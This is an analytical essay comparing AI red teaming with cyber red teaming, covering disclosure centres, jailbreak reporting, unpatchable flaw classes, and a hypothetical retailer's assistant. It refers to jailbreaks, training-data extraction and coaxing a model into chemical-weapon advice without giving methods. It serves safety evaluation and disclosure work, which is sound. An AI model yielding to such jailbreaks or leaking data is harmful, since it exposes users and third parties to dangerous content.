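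The claim about tools is weaker, because testers tend to find the kinds of problems their tools are designed to find. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* illustrates this with a test of a bank's security. Lockpicks help a team that is testing the doors, but they would look suspicious on someone trying to talk their way past the staff. Similarly, Metasploit does not help testers notice that an image generator draws every cleaner as a woman.

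A combined test also costs more than a narrow one. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, from 2025, gives prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the full stack. A small retailer may be able to afford only one half of a combined test.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also wants AI evaluators to build on what software security has learned. But CISA's *AI Red Teaming* classes the practice as part of software testing and evaluation, which covers safety as well as security. This category is broader than the one Sinha and colleagues propose, and it more easily includes failures that involve no attacker.

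### Evidence from 168 papers

Sinha and colleagues compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming to show how much the two fields differ. The papers come from an earlier review published by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). Six of the seven researchers had also worked on that review.

Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component. None reported planning an engagement with the system's owner, scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting conventional software. The security papers covered the stages of a test better, but none described an attack on an AI component. Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a vendor's summary of the review, says that 93 of the AI papers dealt only with direct prompts and that eight reported responsible disclosure. (It also gives the share of jailbreaking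 attacks as 85%, which does not match 93 out of 99, so its figures need some caution.)

Sinha and colleagues do not explain how the reviewers decided whether a paper covered a stage, so these counts may make AI red teaming look worse than it is. The researchers who invented GCG, for example, had no client to agree rules of engagement with, and so no reason to write about planning. The absence of planning from a paper about an attack method is little evidence of how red teamers work.

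Published papers are also a poor sample of what companies do. Microsoft's red team, for example, exploits outdated software as well as models. The security papers may lack attacks on models because many of them date from before companies put language models in their products, but Sinha and colleagues do not give the dates. The comparison is good evidence that the two groups of researchers write about different things, but weak evidence that working testers skip the missing stages.

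One of their examples is a better argument for shared disclosure. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness. Better coordination might have prevented this, because someone already knew about the flaw and how to reduce it.

### Harm without a break-in

Sinha and colleagues say their opponents think that AI systems and software differ in kind. They cite, among other sources, a security vendor's blog post, also published as Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*. According to the post, models can behave differently as a conversation develops, and safety failures can come from behaviour that nobody wrote into the code, so conventional scanners miss them. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind,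 the vulnerabilities do not, because attackers don't sort their opportunities into "AI problems" and "software problems".

That is a fair answer to the complaint about scanners, but a stronger objection is that some failures involve no unauthorised access. CSET describes a cyber red team as trying to gain such access to a particular target. A customer who asks the retailer's assistant for a threatening letter to a neighbour already has access, uses the chat window as intended and receives text, which the assistant is meant to produce. The assistant uses the same ability to write a firm letter to a late supplier. Piao, Li and Woods (2026) studied AI vendors' bug bounty and disclosure policies, and their title, *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, describes the difficulty well.

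The same jailbreak can also work on one attempt and fail on another, so testers report how often it succeeds, whereas security testers can often report whether a flaw is still there.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. The participants and raters in *Adversarial Nibbler* rarely agreed about stereotypes, whereas nobody at a bank disputes that a stranger emptying a customer's account is harmful. CSET calls red teaming highly subjective because a company has to predict how its model will affect the world before it can choose testers and scenarios.

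The statistical objection is the easiest to answer. Security testers already measure how many employees click on a fake phishing email, and some software attacks work only when the timing is right. Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised tests and deliberate searches for rare failures, and a security team could learn to run both.

Their answer on harm is less complete. They accept that conventional red teams mainly consider harm to organisations, and that AI can also cause psychological and social harms. They recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists about these harms, and chemists or virologists about weapons. They also want protection and support for testers who have to look at disturbing material. These recommendations are sensible, but consulting experts does not settle who decides when the experts disagree with each other or with the people shown in an image.

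Bajema (2024), in *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI*, had already objected to relying on a single tool "recycled from cybersecurity" and called for a range of strategies. Sinha and colleagues' argument is compatible with that, as long as teams other than security are also funded.

### Separate disclosure centres

Sinha and colleagues associate the opposing view with proposals for separate AI disclosure centres and for AI bug bounties with their own rules. There are good reasons to want these, since a centre set up for software vulnerabilities may have no use for a report that a model gives worse advice to women than to men. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* criticises the reporting of flaws that affect everyone to only one company, and argues that coordinated disclosure should extend beyond security.

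Another difficulty is legal. *FLARE-AI*, the paper behind the reporting tool of that name, surveys 12 existing reporting systems and finds five recurring problems, including a lack of guidance for strict-liability cases, where a person can break the law regardless of intent. A tester who saves an illegal image as evidence may be in this position, and attaching the image to an ordinary vulnerability form is dangerous.

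But the people proposing new institutions don't clearly oppose security practice. The proposal for standard flaw reports and rules of engagement, which Longpre and Appel (2025) introduced in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, had 34 authors, including security specialists. Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the team was talking to partners about piloting its Disclosure Coordination Center.

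FLARE-AI has since brought the two sides closer. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the tool resembles the platform that the SEI's CERT Coordination Center runs for software vulnerabilities. A user fills in one form and can send it to the SEI, government agencies, incident databases, model-hosting platforms or developers. MIT says only a few organisations receive reports at this demonstration stage.

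A shared form that sends reports to different people seems better than a complete merger or a complete split. A missing permission check can go to the security coordinator, and a pattern of stereotypes to people who know how to assess it. Sinha and colleagues have a stake in the outcome, because several of them work at the SEI, which already runs one of the main coordination centres.

### Flaws that ordinary computing cannot patch

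Nobody knows how to patch jailbreaks as a class, but Sinha and colleagues argue that normal security work already includes flaws with no practical complete fix. Their example is Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and runs them early. An attacker can use traces of this early work to infer secret data. A complete repair would sacrifice much of the speed that the guessing provides.

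They also cite the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share routes for internet traffic. The basic protocol lets a network announce itself as the route to addresses it does not own, and other networks may accept the announcement. Too much of the internet depends on the protocol for it to be replaced.

The industry has learned to cope with both. Engineers patch particular attacks where they can, make the rest harder to carry out, and add layers of defence in case one fails. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, with longer disclosure periods and more parties involved, especially for open models. They also suggest separating types of weakness from individual flaws, as security catalogues do. Role-play jailbreaks might be one type, with separate entries for specific attacks. That would help with the numbering problem, although someone would still have to decide when two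 wordings are the same attack.

The comparison shows that a flaw can belong to security even if nobody can fully repair it. It does not answer the objection about contested harms, because everyone agrees that a stolen password is a loss, but researchers may not agree that a stereotyped picture is a failure. Researchers also understand how Spectre leaks data, but often cannot explain why a jailbreak works. Sinha and colleagues point out that testers treat closed-source programs as black boxes too, but somebody has the source code for those programs and can read it.

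They did see one advantage for AI in September 2025: companies were not yet locked into insecure designs the way the internet is locked into its routing protocol. That advantage shrinks each time a company releases a product that relies on a model's refusals to protect money or data.

### Questions to ask before building

Majumdar and colleagues also want AI testers to learn from security, including its reporting practices and its frameworks for describing attackers. But they think red teaming should question a plan as well as attack the finished product. They mention *Ipcha Mistabra*, a unit that Israeli intelligence set up after the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue against prevailing assumptions. Before the war, analysts had agreed that Arab troop movements were not a threat.

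They divide an AI system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI, who the system might harm, and what it must never do. During design, it looks at how the parts could interact badly and whether users might rely on the system too much. At the data stage, it checks which groups the training data underrepresents. After a system is retired, personal data can remain in backups, and the staff who knew how it failed can move on. Tests of the model help direct these wider reviews, which in turn suggest what to test.

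For many of the retailer's refunds, a form with an order number and a button might have been enough.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what happens after release. It distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate or biased, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using the system. It proposes that evaluators first ask the people involved what matters in a particular setting. Red teaming would then look for failures, and field testing would measure how often they happen in ordinary use, which *Adversarial Nibbler* could not do.

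The history of AI red teaming also gives a reason not to treat it purely as security work. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* traces public red teaming exercises to public issues such as content moderation, as well as to military and computer security. Moderators have long had to decide which words and pictures are harmful, and to whom, which penetration testers don't usually do.

It is hard to say where this broader view of red teaming stops. If reviewing a business plan, checking data and deleting backups all count, a company could claim to have done red teaming by holding a few meetings. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes just for show unless someone tracks the problems and verifies the fixes. They offer no experiment showing that their approach finds more problems, and they concede that cybersecurity practices may not transfer to probabilistic systems.

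Early questions cannot replace later attacks either, because nobody at a planning meeting could have known how often the assistant would send Ben's order number to the refund tool. Security engineers also review designs before anyone writes the code, and Sinha and colleagues want more of this for AI, so some of the disagreement is about what to call the work.

### Three failures compared

The argument for making AI red teaming part of security testing is strongest when there is an attacker and a clear rule to break. The table applies the argument's main premises to three failures.

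| Premise | Refund tool with no permission check | Dangerous chemical advice | Demeaning stereotypes in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use the weakest part | True | True, but the weakest part may be another company's product | Irrelevant if nobody is attacking |
| AI products are mostly software | True, and the software contains the flaw | True, but the model holds the knowledge | True, but the model may be the source of the bias |
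| Existing security practice can be reused | Almost all of it | Planning and threat modelling, with changes to disclosure | Planning, records and retesting |

Sinha and colleagues are almost entirely right about the refund tool, because a conventional penetration test can show that the flaw exists and confirm that the repair works. A design review could have prevented the flaw with less effort than a test would need to find it.

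Suppose a customer gets the assistant to explain how to make a chemical weapon. The customer is an adversary with a goal, so a threat model is still useful. It may show that a search engine, or a model with poorer safeguards, would be an easier route to the same information. Sinha and colleagues repeat the criticism that jailbreak researchers often fail to consider whether a web search would produce the same content.

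The consultant can get an answer from the model, but judging that answer takes a chemist. CSET suggests testing a version of the model without safeguards alongside the protected one. If the unprotected model also gives useless chemistry answers, the safeguards are preventing little harm on that subject.

Jailbreak reporting needs some of the formality of security reporting, but with stricter control of the details. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's experience, researchers have needed personal contacts to get a jailbreak to the right team, and most do not have them. A secure channel open to anyone would help.

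CSET suggests restricting what a model can do instead of listing everything it can't. The retailer, unlike the developer of a general-purpose model, could do this by limiting its assistant to orders, deliveries and products. Attackers would still try to get around the limit, but testers would have a clearer boundary to test, and chemistry would fall outside it without anyone having to list dangerous chemicals.

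An image generator can produce stereotypes without being attacked. Suppose the retailer's marketing staff ask for pictures of shop managers and cleaners, and the generator draws nearly every manager as a white man and nearly every cleaner as a woman with darker skin. Looking for the system's weakest part would not have revealed this problem.

Microsoft's test for stereotypes shows that a security team can do this work, although labelling the people in many pictures is more like survey research than penetration testing. Ordinary software may partly correct the stereotypes, for instance by adding variety to prompts before they reach the model.

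It is harder to decide what the right pictures would be. The retailer could aim for equal numbers of men and women, or match the actual share of each among shop managers, and reasonable people will disagree about which is better. Sinha and colleagues advise consulting a sociologist, who could inform that choice but would not settle it. Schwartz and colleagues offer a better starting point because they would involve the people affected before deciding what to measure, though the retailer may have to choose a standard before everyone agrees. The security team can then keep the records and repeat the test after each update, but it should not set the standard.
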